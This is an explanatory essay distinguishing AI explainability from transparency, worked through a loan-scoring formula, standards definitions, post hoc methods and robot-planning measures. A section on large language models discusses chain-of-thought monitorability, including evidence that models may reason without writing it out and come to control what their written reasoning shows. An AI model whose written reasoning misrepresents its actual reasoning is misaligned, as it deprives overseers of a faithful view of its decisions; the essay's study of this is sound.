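# Explainability as a Property of AI Systems and Transparency as Users' Expectations

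## Two questions about an opaque system, and the words used for them

People want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be explainable and transparent, especially systems that help make decisions about human beings. Loosely, a system is explainable if someone can say why it did what it did, and transparent if the people who deal with it know what to expect of it. This is only one way to distinguish the terms. Engineers, lawyers and standards bodies often use them as synonyms, and some authors use them in nearly the opposite way.

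The demand for both grew with machine learning. People wrote the rules and data structures of early AI programs themselves, and Héder, a researcher at the Hungarian institute SZTAKI, recounts that they knew they could open a program up and follow it. In machine learning, a computer instead produces a mass of numbers by fitting a model to examples. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a deep neural network, the kind of model behind most recent progress, has hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. Today's largest language models are far bigger. Nobody can find the reason for an output by reading through these numbers. A system is opaque when the people who need reasons for its outputs cannot trace the outputs to any.

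### A refused loan

An example small enough to work by hand keeps the two qualities apart. A lender scores each applicant with the formula

score = 600 + 2 × income − 3 × debt − 40 × missed payments

where income and debt are in thousands, and approves anyone who reaches 620. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and one missed payment. The score comes to 600 + 80 − 30 − 40 = 610, and the lender refuses the loan.

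With this formula, the lender can easily explain the refusal. The applicant fell 10 points short and the missed payment took off 40, so a clean record would have meant a score of 650 and a loan. An extra 5 of income would also have closed the gap, as would paying off a little over 3.3 of the debt. Each of these statements is an explanation, an account of why the system gave this output in terms that its audience can follow. All of them are correct, but the one about debt is more useful to the applicant than the one about the missed payment, because the applicant can still pay down the debt but can't undo the missed payment.

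Whether the applicant could have foreseen the refusal depends on what they believed beforehand as well as on the formula. Suppose they assumed that anyone who earns four times what they owe is a safe borrower. This assumption is a mental model, a person's working picture of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. It gives the right answer for someone with the same income and debt and a clean record, but the wrong answer here because it leaves out missed payments. Héder traces designers' concern with mental models to a 1986 book in which Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores argued that a system should reflect how its users already picture the domain they use it in.

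From here on, *explainability* means a system's built-in capacity to have a stated aspect of its behaviour explained to a stated group of people. *Transparency* means that the people dealing with a system have accurate and stable expectations of its behaviour. An expectation is stable if it stays correct across similar cases, over time and through updates. A builder can check explainability before anyone has applied for a loan. Transparency exists only in people's expectations, so the same formula may be transparent to the lender's staff but not to its applicants. Many official texts use "transparency" to mean that a firm hands over information, which is called *disclosure* here.

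### Who is asking

Suppose a software firm wrote the formula and sold it to the lender. The firm is the *provider*, which builds and supplies the system, and the lender is the *deployer*, which uses it in its work. The applicant is the *affected person*, the person the system helps make a decision about. A lender that wrote its own formula would be both provider and deployer.

These labels are no more settled than the main two. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, calls the builder the "developer" and notes that people sometimes call the deployer the "provider". The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an agreement among mostly wealthy democracies, uses "AI actors" for those who play an active part in a system's life and "stakeholders" for those actors and everyone the system affects. A loan applicant is therefore a stakeholder but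 not an actor. "User" is the most ambiguous label. ISO/IEC (2025), the two international bodies that issue joint technical standards, apply it to both a judge who consults a defendant's risk score and a loan applicant, although the judge has chosen to consult the system and the applicant may not know it exists.

Whether a system is opaque also depends on who is asking. The lender's formula is plain to the lender but opaque to an applicant who sees only a refusal letter. In the same specification, TS 6254, ISO/IEC separated two conditions that people often call a "black box". A *closed box* is a system from which an outsider can obtain only outputs. An *opaque box* is a model that does not hold its criteria in an intelligible form, however much of it one can inspect. The lender's formula behind a web page is a closed box until the lender publishes it. A neural network that anyone can download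 is not a closed box, but it is still an opaque box because a structure of millions of parameters is usually not intelligible. Héder likewise observes that people can examine every bit of a machine-learned model without understanding it.

### The definitions side by side

The basic international vocabulary is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), numbered 22989 and still in its first edition. A draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), concerns generative AI. The 2022 text, as ITI quote it, defines explainability as the property of a system "to express important factors influencing the AI system results" so that humans can understand them. ITI add that such an explanation gives the reasons for a decision without arguing that it was the best one. The lender would therefore have to name income, debt and missed payments,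 but would not have to justify the weight given to each.

Orange, the French telecoms company, reports on its research blog that the 2022 standard defines transparency as making appropriate information about the system available to the relevant stakeholders, which is disclosure. The standard's closest term for transparency as expectation is *predictability*, which Holistic AI, an AI governance company, quotes as a property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". The match is imperfect because predictability belongs to the system. A lender with a simple formula that never changes could reasonably claim it even if every applicant guessed the outcome wrong.

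In September 2025, ISO/IEC revised the first of these definitions in TS 6254. Explainability is now what "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The system no longer has to express anything itself, because an analyst's study of it also counts. The new definition also replaces "humans" with a particular audience and "results" with "behaviour", which covers patterns across many decisions, including future ones. The lender's refusal rate for people with a missed payment is therefore now among the things to explain.

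The wording on transparency has also changed. The 2022 standard says information is "made available" to stakeholders, while TS 6254 says it is "communicated" to them. Two months after TS 6254, a separate standard classifying the information a firm might disclose (ISO/IEC, 2025) used "receive" in its introduction and "made available" in its body. A lender could satisfy the weakest term, "made available", by posting the formula somewhere on its website, and the strongest, "receive", by delivering it to the applicant. None of these terms covers what the applicant then believes.

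European usage is broader. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines that made transparency a requirement for trustworthy AI and divided it into three parts. PANELFIT, an EU research project on the ethics and law of information technology, describes them. *Traceability* means documenting the data and processes behind a decision. *Explainability* covers both the technical process and the human decisions around it. *Communication* means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, what it can do, how accurate it is and where it fails. This information would help an applicant form expectations, although the guidelines require only that people receive it.

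The OECD revised its Recommendation in 2023 and again in May 2024, when it clarified what information AI actors should give. The current principle is headed "Transparency and explainability", but its text never uses the word "explainability". Under it, AI actors commit to "transparency and responsible disclosure" and to providing meaningful information for four purposes. Our lender would have to foster a general understanding of what its scoring can and cannot do, make applicants aware that they are dealing with it, where feasible and useful give them the factors or logic behind the result in plain language, and give refused applicants enough information to challenge the refusal. The OECD gives its definitions in a separate commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. There it concedes that transparency "carries multiple meanings", lists disclosure of the use of AI first,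 and takes explainability to mean enabling the people affected by an outcome to understand how it came about.

Researchers mostly distinguish the terms differently. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in a survey of about 400 works, call interpretability a *passive* characteristic of a model, the level at which it makes sense to a human observer, and treat transparency as a synonym. They call explainability *active* because it denotes any action or procedure by which a model clarifies its internal functions. On this view, a transparent model is one that people can understand by itself, and the survey sorts such models by levels that the computer scientist Zachary Lipton had proposed. The survey does not keep to the distinction consistently, since a few lines later it defines interpretability as "the ability to explain", which sounds active.

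In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, Esposito (2023) adopts the distinction between passive and active and uses it to argue that a system can be explainable without being transparent. Esposito treats transparency as an intrinsic trait of the machine, and explainability as the process by which the machine makes itself understandable to a user. This nearly reverses the usage fixed above, in which explainability is a property of the system and transparency is something users expect. Researchers in robot planning use a related word, "explicable", to describe robot behaviour that matches what an observer expected, so their term resembles "explainable" but refers to expectations.

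| Source | Its "explainability" | Its "transparency" | Translation of that "transparency" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | The system expresses the important factors behind its results | Appropriate information is available | Disclosure |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) | A given audience can comprehend the reasons for behaviour | Appropriate information reaches stakeholders | Disclosure |
| EU expert group (2019), in PANELFIT | People can explain the technical process and the human decisions around it | Traceability, explainability and communication | Record-keeping, explainability and disclosure |
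| OECD commentary | Affected people can understand how an outcome came about | Mainly disclosure that AI is in use and how it works | Disclosure |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | The model gives details or reasons to an audience | The model is understandable by itself | Interpretable by design |
| Esposito | The system makes itself understandable to a user | The workings are accessible as built | Interpretable by design |

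No single one of these texts defines explainability as a built-in capacity and transparency as a state of expectation. The definition of explainability is close to ISO/IEC's 2025 definition. The definition of transparency combines the 2022 idea of predictability with Héder's point that transparency is always relative to what particular people know. This choice of vocabulary is useful because it provides a separate word for each question about the loan.

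### Which disagreements survive

A fair test of whether two definitions conflict is whether they would require the lender to do anything different. By this test, much of the disagreement is only about words. The EU group treats explainability as part of transparency, while ISO/IEC TS 6254 makes explainability the umbrella term and leaves transparency out of it. This difference doesn't affect applicants. Similarly, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would call the lender's formula transparent from the day someone wrote it down, while in the vocabulary used here it is transparent to nobody who holds false expectations of it. Both statements are true, so there is no dispute. ISO/IEC seem to agree, since they regret a "terminological inconsistency" in the field and offer guidance on legal requirements whichever label a regulator has chosen.

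Confusion over terms can cause problems once it gets into law. In 2022, ITI complained that the draft EU AI Act used "transparency" in one article to mean something close to interpretability and in another to mean telling people that they are talking to a machine. ITI said this made it hard for firms to see how the two duties were related.

Even after every word has been translated, the definitions still differ, including in who has to understand the explanation. A provider could meet the 2022 ISO/IEC wording with a chart that only its engineers can read, since engineers are humans, and ITI note that many explanation tools exist to help engineers fix bugs. The OECD's definition would rule out such a chart because the affected people have to understand. ISO/IEC's "given human audience" leaves the audience to be specified, and that choice changes the content of the explanation. In TS 6254,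 ISO/IEC suggest explanations of the system's inner workings for developers and, for end users, explanations that stress what they can comprehend and control, so our applicant would hear about the debt.

The texts also differ over how much should be explained. The formula accounts for the score of 610, but not for the cut-off at 620 or the lender's decision to judge people by formula at all. Those are human choices, and the EU group wanted explanations of them to be available. A definition that covers only the factors behind a result lets the lender leave both choices unexplained.

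A harder disagreement is whether an explanation has to report what produced the output. TS 6254 distinguishes a *rationale*, which identifies causes that did affect the decision, from a *justification*, which gives grounds that would suffice for it, whether or not the system used them. ISO/IEC accept either as the basis of an explanation. Suppose the lender writes, "We refuse applicants who have missed a payment." That would suffice for this refusal, but it misstates the formula, under which an applicant with the same debt, the same missed payment and an income of 60 scores 650 and gets the loan. Esposito accepts explanations that differ from the machine's own process, so long as users can make sense of them and contest the result. By contrast, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, following an earlier survey, associate explainability with an account that is an accurate proxy for the decision maker.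 The stricter view looks better in the loan case, because anyone who believed the lender's sentence would have a worse mental model than before and might not reapply after a pay rise.

Finally, it matters in practice whether a firm's duty ends when it discloses information or only when people have accurate expectations. Disclosure has the advantage that a firm controls it and an inspector can easily check it, whereas no lender controls what its applicants believe, and some will never read what it sends them. But a lender that mails its formula to every applicant meets the ISO/IEC definitions of transparency even if the applicants can predict their own results no better than before and so have nothing to plan by. To detect this, an inspector would have to ask applicants to predict the scores for new cases and compare their answers with the actual scores.

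## Explainability as something built into a system

Nobody can say whether the lender's system is explainable until someone adds what needs explaining, and to whom. Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, put these additions into the definition itself. A non-functional requirement is a demand on how well software works, such as its speed or security, and they wanted engineers to be able to specify and verify explainability in the same way. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, set their definition beside three others. In words, it runs:

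*A system S is explainable if and only if some means M can produce, in a context C, an explanation of X with respect to an aspect Y, for a target group G.*

X is the *explanandum*, the thing that needs explaining. A piece of information counts as an explanation if processing it in context C makes any representative member of G understand X with respect to Y. The lender can fill in every place:

| Place | In the lender's case |
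|---|---|
| System S | The scoring formula with the web form, records and staff around it |
| Means M | A program that turns stored inputs and weights into a letter |
| Explanandum X | The refusal of one application |
| Aspect Y | What change would have led to approval |
| Target group G | Refused applicants without financial training |
| Context C | Reading a letter at home, with nobody to ask |

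The letter might read, "You were 10 points short. Owing 3,400 less would have been enough." If the aspect to be explained is instead why the cut-off is 620, the same program can't explain it, because the reason isn't in its data. A manager who remembers the decision could then be the means of explanation.

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) discusses most of these places in an earlier version of the definition, which did not yet include the context. Its example is a navigation system that takes a driver off the freeway and straight back on at the next junction because a traffic message has reported an accident. An engineer could read the reason in the message log, but the average driver would need a symbol on the map for an explanation, even though both carry the same information.

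Because the definition refers to "representative" members of a group, an explanation can still count when one driver cannot read maps. This also gives some power to whoever describes the group. Bohlender and Köhl observe that a spoken explanation explains nothing to a deaf person, but still counts for the group if its representative members can hear. A lender could likewise describe its applicants as fluent readers of the national language, and its letters would count as explanations even though some applicants could not understand them.

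Bohlender and Köhl accept the objection that the definition explains "explanation" in terms of "understanding", which itself needs explaining. But they think understanding is easier to study, and they insist that feeling you have understood isn't enough. One could check whether an engineer can fix a bug after reading the explanation, but they warn that an engineer who is simply given the fix can apply it without understanding the bug. The lender's letter has the same weakness, because an applicant can pay off 3,400 and get the loan with no idea how the score works.

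### Does the property belong to the model?

If a lender's formula is explainable to its analysts but not to loan applicants, explainability can look like a fact about people rather than about the formula. An older philosophical view avoids this problem by treating explanation as a relation that either always holds between two things or never does, regardless of the audience. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue that this view is inadequate for automated decisions because the people involved in a decision have to be able to understand it.

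A property can belong to a thing even when it is relative to something else. Table salt dissolves in water but hardly at all in cooking oil, and solubility is still a disposition of the salt. It describes what the salt would do under stated conditions, and the salt's structure is part of the reason. Salt is soluble in water even if it never leaves its packet, and the lender's system is likewise explainable even if no refused applicant asks for a reason. Bohlender and Köhl require only that the means be *able* to produce an explanation, and they leave open whether it does so on demand. When people say "soluble" without naming a liquid, they mean water. Bohlender and Köhl expect "explainable" to acquire similar defaults once each field has settled what must be explainable to whom.

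The comparison is imperfect because the lender's case depends on more than the formula and its audience. A key is a closer comparison, because it can no longer open the door if someone changes the lock, even though the key itself is the same. Similarly, if the lender deletes its stored inputs, it can no longer explain old refusals, even though every weight in the formula is unchanged. The objection is therefore right that explainability isn't a property of the model alone. The number of inputs, their meaning and the form of the calculation belong to the model, while the records, the access to the weights and the program or employee who writes the letter belong to the surrounding system. Explainability also depends on the audience's language, background knowledge and time, which a builder has to find out about and design for.

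Leue and colleagues make part of this division explicit by distinguishing the explaining system from the explained system and giving each its own context. In their example, Bob tries several times to order coffee from a smart machine and gives up. Later, an app on his phone reports that the machine was still cleaning itself. The app explains the machine at a different time and in a different place. When the explaining and explained systems are the same, they call the system *self-explainable*. A scoring program that printed the points for each input next to the total would fit this definition.

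Leue and colleagues' combined definition differs from Köhl and colleagues' in two further ways. An explanation only has to *contribute* to understanding, since explaining often takes several exchanges, and it has to serve a stated goal, such as the user's trust. The first condition is realistic but weak, because even "your score was 610" contributes something. That sentence would fail if the goal were "the applicant can tell what to change", so how strict the definition is depends mostly on who writes the goal. Leue and colleagues also distil nine requirements for an explainable system, including a means of producing explanations, content the audience can interpret, adjustable timing and scope, and models of the system, user and context for deriving the explanation. They check the list only against two invented traffic scenarios, so it is better read as a proposal than as a tested standard.

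### Models that people can follow

A provider can make a system explainable by choosing a model that people can understand, or by adding a method that explains a model they cannot. Policy writers often call the first approach "ante hoc", but Leue and colleagues use that term for an explanation that comes before the event it explains, so "interpretable by design" is the safer name for the first approach.

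Lipton's three levels are different senses in which people can follow a model. A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through the entire calculation from the inputs in a reasonable time. The lender's formula meets this standard, as the hand calculation of the 610 showed, but a version with 300 inputs would take too long, even though the arithmetic is no harder. Size matters for other kinds of model too. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) describes decision trees, which reach a result through a series of questions, as models people can follow, especially when the trees are relatively small.

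*Decomposability* means that each input, weight and step makes sense by itself. "Minus 40 per missed payment" does, so a formula with 300 such terms could still be decomposable, while one with just three inputs, with names like "composite factor 17", would not be. But even a readable weight is easy to misread. If people with large debts also tend to miss payments, the fitting procedure may split their combined effect between the two weights rather arbitrarily. The weight of −3 is the effect of debt on the score, which may differ from its effect on repayment.

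*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the procedure that fitted the model. Suppose the provider chose the weights that minimize total squared error on past loans. If the data are varied enough, only one set of weights does this, and anyone with the data can recompute it. Training a deep neural network usually starts from random numbers, so two runs can produce different networks, and nobody has a comparable guarantee about the result. A formula with 300 obscure inputs could pass this test but fail the other two.

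In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for models people can follow, arguing that developers should use them for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and its reader usually can't tell which. Rudin also argues that models people can follow need not be less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, as in a loan file. A lender can test this with little effort by fitting both kinds of model to its past loans and comparing the errors. The advice is harder to follow for photographs or free text, where nobody can write a short formula over the raw inputs.

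### Explanations produced afterwards

Post hoc methods start from a finished model. One example is a *counterfactual* explanation, which gives a set of inputs close to the original that would have produced a different outcome. A program can search for one just by submitting trial inputs, so the method works even when the model's internals are hidden.

For our applicant, hold the missed payment fixed and let income rise by *a* thousand and debt fall by *b* thousand. Closing the gap takes

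2*a* + 3*b* = 10.

Many pairs satisfy this, so the method needs a measure of closeness to choose between them. If it minimises *a*² + *b*², the answer is *a* = 20/13 and *b* = 30/13, or about 1,540 more income and 2,310 less debt. If it minimises *a* + *b*, the answer is to pay off 3,330 of debt with no change in income. If it counts a thousand of extra income as half as hard to find as a thousand of repayment, the answer is 5,000 more income and no repayment. All three answers are correct for the formula, and whoever picks the measure of closeness decides which one the applicant hears.

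A *feature attribution* divides a score among the inputs, relative to some comparison. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 10 and a quarter of a missed payment, meaning one for every four people. The average score is then 600 + 100 − 30 − 10 = 660, and our applicant is 50 points below it:

- income: 2 × (40 − 50) = −20
- debt: −3 × (10 − 10) = 0
- missed payments: −40 × (1 − 0.25) = −30

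SHAP, a widely used attribution method, gives these numbers for a formula like this one if it treats the inputs as independent. Debt gets zero, even though the earlier advice was to repay debt. The two results are compatible because the attribution compares the applicant with the average person, while the counterfactual compares the applicant with a slightly different version of themselves. If the attribution instead compares the applicant with someone whose inputs are all zero, income's contribution changes from −20 to +80, so an attribution is close to meaningless to the person who receives it unless it includes the comparison used.

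### When an explanation is unfaithful

These calculations are exact because the formula is so simple. Suppose the provider replaces it with a neural network that ignores missed payments and penalises people who have recently moved house. To explain the network, the provider fits a *surrogate*, a simple model that approximates its decisions using only income, debt and missed payments. Recent movers in the data have often missed payments too, so the surrogate matches the network's decision for 95 of 100 past applicants, but it wrongly gives the missed payment as the reason for our applicant's refusal. The applicant waits until the record is clean, moves house in the meantime and is refused again.

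Methods that probe the model directly can fail as well. For example, a rule might refuse anyone with a missed payment or a debt of 10 or more, and our applicant has both. If a method resets one input at a time, the applicant is still refused after each reset. The method therefore assigns zero importance to both inputs, although either alone was enough for a refusal.

Rosenfeld and Richardson define *faithfulness* as how closely the logic in an account of an algorithm matches the algorithm's own logic. They distinguish it from *explicitness*, which is how well the intended user can understand the account. Their *justification*, like ISO/IEC's, need not reflect how the system reached the decision. They discuss a network that scores the similarity of two pictures. Showing the user both pictures can serve as an explanation under one philosophical theory, because the user can then judge the similarity.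 But the pictures would look just as convincing if the network had compared only the backgrounds.

Bohlender and Köhl offer a more practical approach. A map carries information about a city's roads because, if the roads were different, the map would be different. By the same reasoning, a letter that always gives "insufficient credit history" as the reason carries no information about the formula, even when that reason is correct. An inspector could change a weight, generate the letter again and see whether the stated reason changes when it should. This test would catch many unfaithful letters, though passing it would not prove that the letters are faithful.

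Leue and colleagues go further and include correctness in their final definition of an explanation, which is "provably correct" information that measurably contributes to understanding. Under this definition, an unfaithful letter is not an explanation at all, so a firm could not call its system explainable just because customers like its letters. But the word "provably" makes the definition hard to apply. Leue and colleagues have in mind systems that engineers build from explicit models, from which one can deduce an explanation, and they admit that correct models of the surrounding context are already a problem. Such proofs are mostly unavailable for a large learned network, so almost nothing about it would count as explainable, however good the experimental evidence. A requirement to measure faithfulness and publish the error rate would be easier to apply.

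### Why policy should tell the two apart

Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) complain in *Explainable AI Policy* that rules on explainability rarely state which kind they mean. For example, Canada's impact assessment tool calls for a "meaningful explanation" when a system above the lowest impact level denies someone a service, but does not specify what would be technically adequate. A firm could meet that requirement with the lender's formula or with a surrogate that is wrong about one applicant in twenty. Witzel and colleagues call such approximations "estimated AI". They would tolerate them in advertising or web search, but make them at most a last resort in policing, finance and health care, where an error can deprive someone of their rights or harm their health.

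All three work at PolyML, a machine learning company, and their paper presents a new technique for building explainable models, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their argument is still good for loans, where a model people can follow is available and a wrong reason leads them to fix the wrong thing. It is less convincing as a case against all post hoc explanations. The counterfactuals above came after the decision and were exactly right because they used the formula itself. The risk comes from approximation, so a regulator would do better to ask how far an explanation can depart from the model than when someone produced it. A rule that required only interpretability by design would not help a bank customer who, as Witzel and colleagues concede, may still find such a model meaningless.

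### Large language models in 2026

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, cites mortgage assessment as a case where AI's opacity is a legal barrier to using it, because the law requires explainable decisions. Suppose our lender still wants a large language model to read bank statements and decide on loans.

No one can simulate such a model by hand, and whether people can at least understand its parts is an open research question. Some encouraging evidence came in late 2026, when the research company Goodfire argued that neurons, the small units inside these networks, are more interpretable than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire could remove the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model while its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single describable role, and automatically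 written descriptions helped predict their behaviour. The post cautions that outsiders don't know whether this holds for the leading laboratories' unpublished designs. The finding also concerns individual neurons, while the reason for a refusal would lie in how a great many of them combine.

Two leading teams have turned away from seeking a complete account. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their group at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to decompose networks into interpretable components and describe how they interact, but now gives more weight to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.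 A lender shouldn't plan on having full understanding soon, although these changes in priorities don't show that it is impossible.

Much of the current work is post hoc. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts from a model's middle layers by averaging how small changes in a layer's activity affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noise from some positions in a text spoils the average. Their improved version groups similar activity, mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts, and recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. They present this as an early result. Like the lender's surrogate, the lens is a simple stand-in for a complicated model, here one linear map per layer, so its faithfulness needs checking.

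The *chain of thought*, the working that many models write before they answer, is a more convenient source of reasons. A lender could read it without special tools, and the model would be self-explainable if the text were faithful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described it as a valuable but imperfect opportunity for oversight. They warned that this opportunity might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

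The evidence since then mostly supports the warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect measures: how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Better text prediction in the first stage of training improved unwritten reasoning, as did some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and training on text from other models could both increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI call both measures imperfect, but expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models grow more capable. Lindsey reports the same tendency at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity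 is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link with text prediction and urged every leading laboratory to publish its own figures, as OpenAI had done. The link is a problem for anyone who wants explainable models, because better text prediction is also a main source of their ability.

Developers can also train models to write more informative reasoning, at least in experiments. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. This stage helped in all three models tested whose reasoning had become less useful to readers after other training. It also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer in models without that damage. This is explainability built in by training, and probably the most hopeful result here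 for a lender that wants readable reasons. But text can be informative about an output without containing its cause. In the example of the house movers, "missed payment" predicted most refusals even though it did not explain any of them.

Most of these methods serve researchers who can inspect or retrain the model. In Köhl and colleagues' terms, the leading language models are explainable in some aspects, to specialists, in a laboratory. A refused applicant belongs to a different group in a different context, and cannot yet count on getting the real reason from the model. The lender can still keep the refusal explainable by changing the system around the model. The language model can extract income, debt and missed payments from the documents, while the old formula still calculates the score. How the model read a bank statement would remain opaque, but a misreading would produce a wrong figure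 for income or debt, which the applicant is well placed to notice.

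## Transparency as stable expectations in users

To notice a wrong income figure in a refusal letter, applicants have to know their own income and expect the lender to have used it. The provider can design the letter, but the expectation also comes from earlier loans, advice from friends and whatever the lender has published. A system is transparent when expectations like this one are good. They can be good or bad in several ways, which a full definition has to cover:

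*A system is transparent to a group G with respect to a behaviour B to the extent that members of G predict B correctly in new cases, are about as confident as they are accurate, and go on predicting B correctly across similar cases, over time and through updates.*

The group matters because an average across groups can hide the differences between them. If ten loan officers predict every decision correctly and ninety applicants predict half of them correctly, the overall accuracy is 55%, which describes neither group.

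Users may need to predict a system's behaviour only roughly or in detail. Many applicants only need to know whether they would get a loan, whereas an employee who sets interest rates by score has to predict the score itself. Users can also expect a certain kind of mistake. If a language model reads the bank statements, the most useful expectation for staff may be that it misreads blurry scans.

Users' confidence in their expectations matters because it affects whether they act on them. An applicant who correctly guesses that they would be approved but doesn't trust the guess may never apply. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson describe trust as calibrated when users have a mental model of the system, rely on it within its capabilities and know its limits.

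Whether users' expectations hold across cases depends partly on the model. Under the lender's formula, an extra thousand of income always adds two points, so applicants can use what they learn from one case in the next. A neural network may behave less evenly, so someone who correctly predicts the result for an income of 40 thousand could still be wrong about 41 thousand. Expectations can also fail over time, for instance if the lender raises its cut-off every December, or all at once when the provider replaces the formula.

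A belief can also last without being a stable expectation in this sense. For example, an applicant could believe for life that earning four times what they owe is enough to get a loan.

### Expectations that people refuse to give up

People hold on to some expectations deliberately. In *A Sociological Theory of Law* (Luhmann, 2014), first published in German in 1972, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished "cognitive" expectations, called predictive here, from normative ones by whether the holder learns from disappointment. His 1992 lecture *Are There Still Indispensable Norms in Our Society?* (Luhmann, 2008) describes norms as expectations that people keep even when events frustrate them. On this account, people who say what "ought" to happen claim "the right to refuse learning".

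Suppose the lender promises an answer within 14 days and takes 20. An applicant with a predictive expectation concludes that answers take about 20 days. An applicant with a normative expectation complains and still believes the lender owes them an answer within 14 days next time. The same person can hold both expectations, planning for 20 days and complaining about the delay. Luhmann allows for this, since people expect conduct that follows the norm even when they anticipate different conduct.

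Only predictive expectations can be accurate in the sense that transparency requires, so the wording of questions to applicants matters. If asked "What do you expect the lender to do about people who have recently moved house?", some applicants may describe what will happen and others what would be fair. It is better to ask "Will the lender approve this person?" and to ask separately whether it should.

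A system can be transparent in this sense and still be unfair. If every applicant knew that the lender's network penalised recent movers, the network would be transparent in that respect, but applicants could still object to the penalty. They would be better placed to complain, because they would know what to complain about. A lender therefore can't answer a complaint about unfairness by showing that the applicant expected to be refused.

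A published rule supports both kinds of expectation. Applicants can use it to predict their results and to hold the lender to that rule. If the lender stops following the rule without telling them, their predictions fail and they have grounds to complain.

### How robot planners model an observer

Researchers in robot planning have written expectations as formulas. They usually consider a person watching a robot that plans with a model of its own situation, goals, abilities and action costs. The person's model of the robot may differ from the robot's own. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, tried to clarify the field's overlapping terms. Behaviour is *explicable* if it is close to a plan the observer expects, *legible* if it reveals which goal the robot is pursuing, and *predictable* if the observer can foresee how it will continue. Some planning researchers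 call legibility "transparency", which is narrower than the usage here.

Earlier work on legibility assumed an observer who considers several possible goals, including the true one, while work on explicability and predictability assumed an observer with a single model of the robot. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) combined these definitions by letting the observer also suspect that all of their models are wrong. An extra model, M₀, represents this suspicion as a random agent for which every possible behaviour is equally likely.

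The observer starts with a probability P(M) for each model and sees some initial behaviour *o*. Bayes' rule then gives the updated probability:

P(M | *o*) = P(*o* | M) × P(M) ÷ the sum of P(*o* | M′) × P(M′) over all models M′

The three scores are proportional to these quantities:

- explicability: the sum of P(M | *o*) over every model except M₀
- legibility: the sum of P(M | *o*) over every model except M₀ that has the robot's true goal
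- predictability: the sum, over all models, of P(the robot's actual continuation | *o*, M) × P(M | *o*)

The paper's predictability formula has P(M) where it should have P(M | *o*). Taken literally, it would ignore how the behaviour so far has changed the probabilities of the observer's models.

The formulas also need P(*o* | M), the probability of the behaviour under each model. A common choice makes a plan's probability proportional to e^(−β × cost), so the observer expects lower-cost plans more. With β = 0, cost makes no difference and the result is M₀. As β grows, the observer comes to expect only the lowest-cost plans.

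A small example, adapted from the paper's office robot but with invented numbers, shows how the scores differ. The robot is going to fetch coffee. The observer gives probabilities of 0.45 to coffee, 0.45 to mail and 0.10 to M₀. There are five possible routes:

- Two start down a shared corridor, and one of them leads to the coffee and the other to the mail.
- Two start with a right turn, and the observer considers them equally good ways to the coffee.
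- One takes a long detour past the bins to the coffee.

| First move | P(move), coffee | P(move), mail | P(move), M₀ | Explicability | Legibility | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Right turn | 0.58 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Detour | 0.02 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

For the corridor, multiplying each initial probability by the probability of the move gives 0.18 for coffee, 0.45 for mail and 0.04 for M₀. Dividing each by their total, 0.67, gives updated probabilities of about 0.27, 0.67 and 0.06. Explicability is 0.27 + 0.67 = 0.94, and legibility is 0.27. A robot fetching coffee would always go on to the coffee, one fetching mail never would, and a random one would half the time, so predictability is 0.27 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.30.

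The corridor hardly surprises anyone, but the observer still can't tell where the robot is going. After the detour, the observer knows how the robot will continue because there is only one way to go, but thinks something unknown is more likely than not happening. This agrees with Chakraborti and colleagues, who point out that a plan can be explicable but unpredictable, or predictable but inexplicable.

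Without M₀, the detour's legibility would be a perfect 1, because no robot fetching mail would go that way. Older methods could choose absurd routes just to rule out other goals. With M₀, every term in the legibility sum also appears in the explicability sum, so legibility can never exceed explicability.

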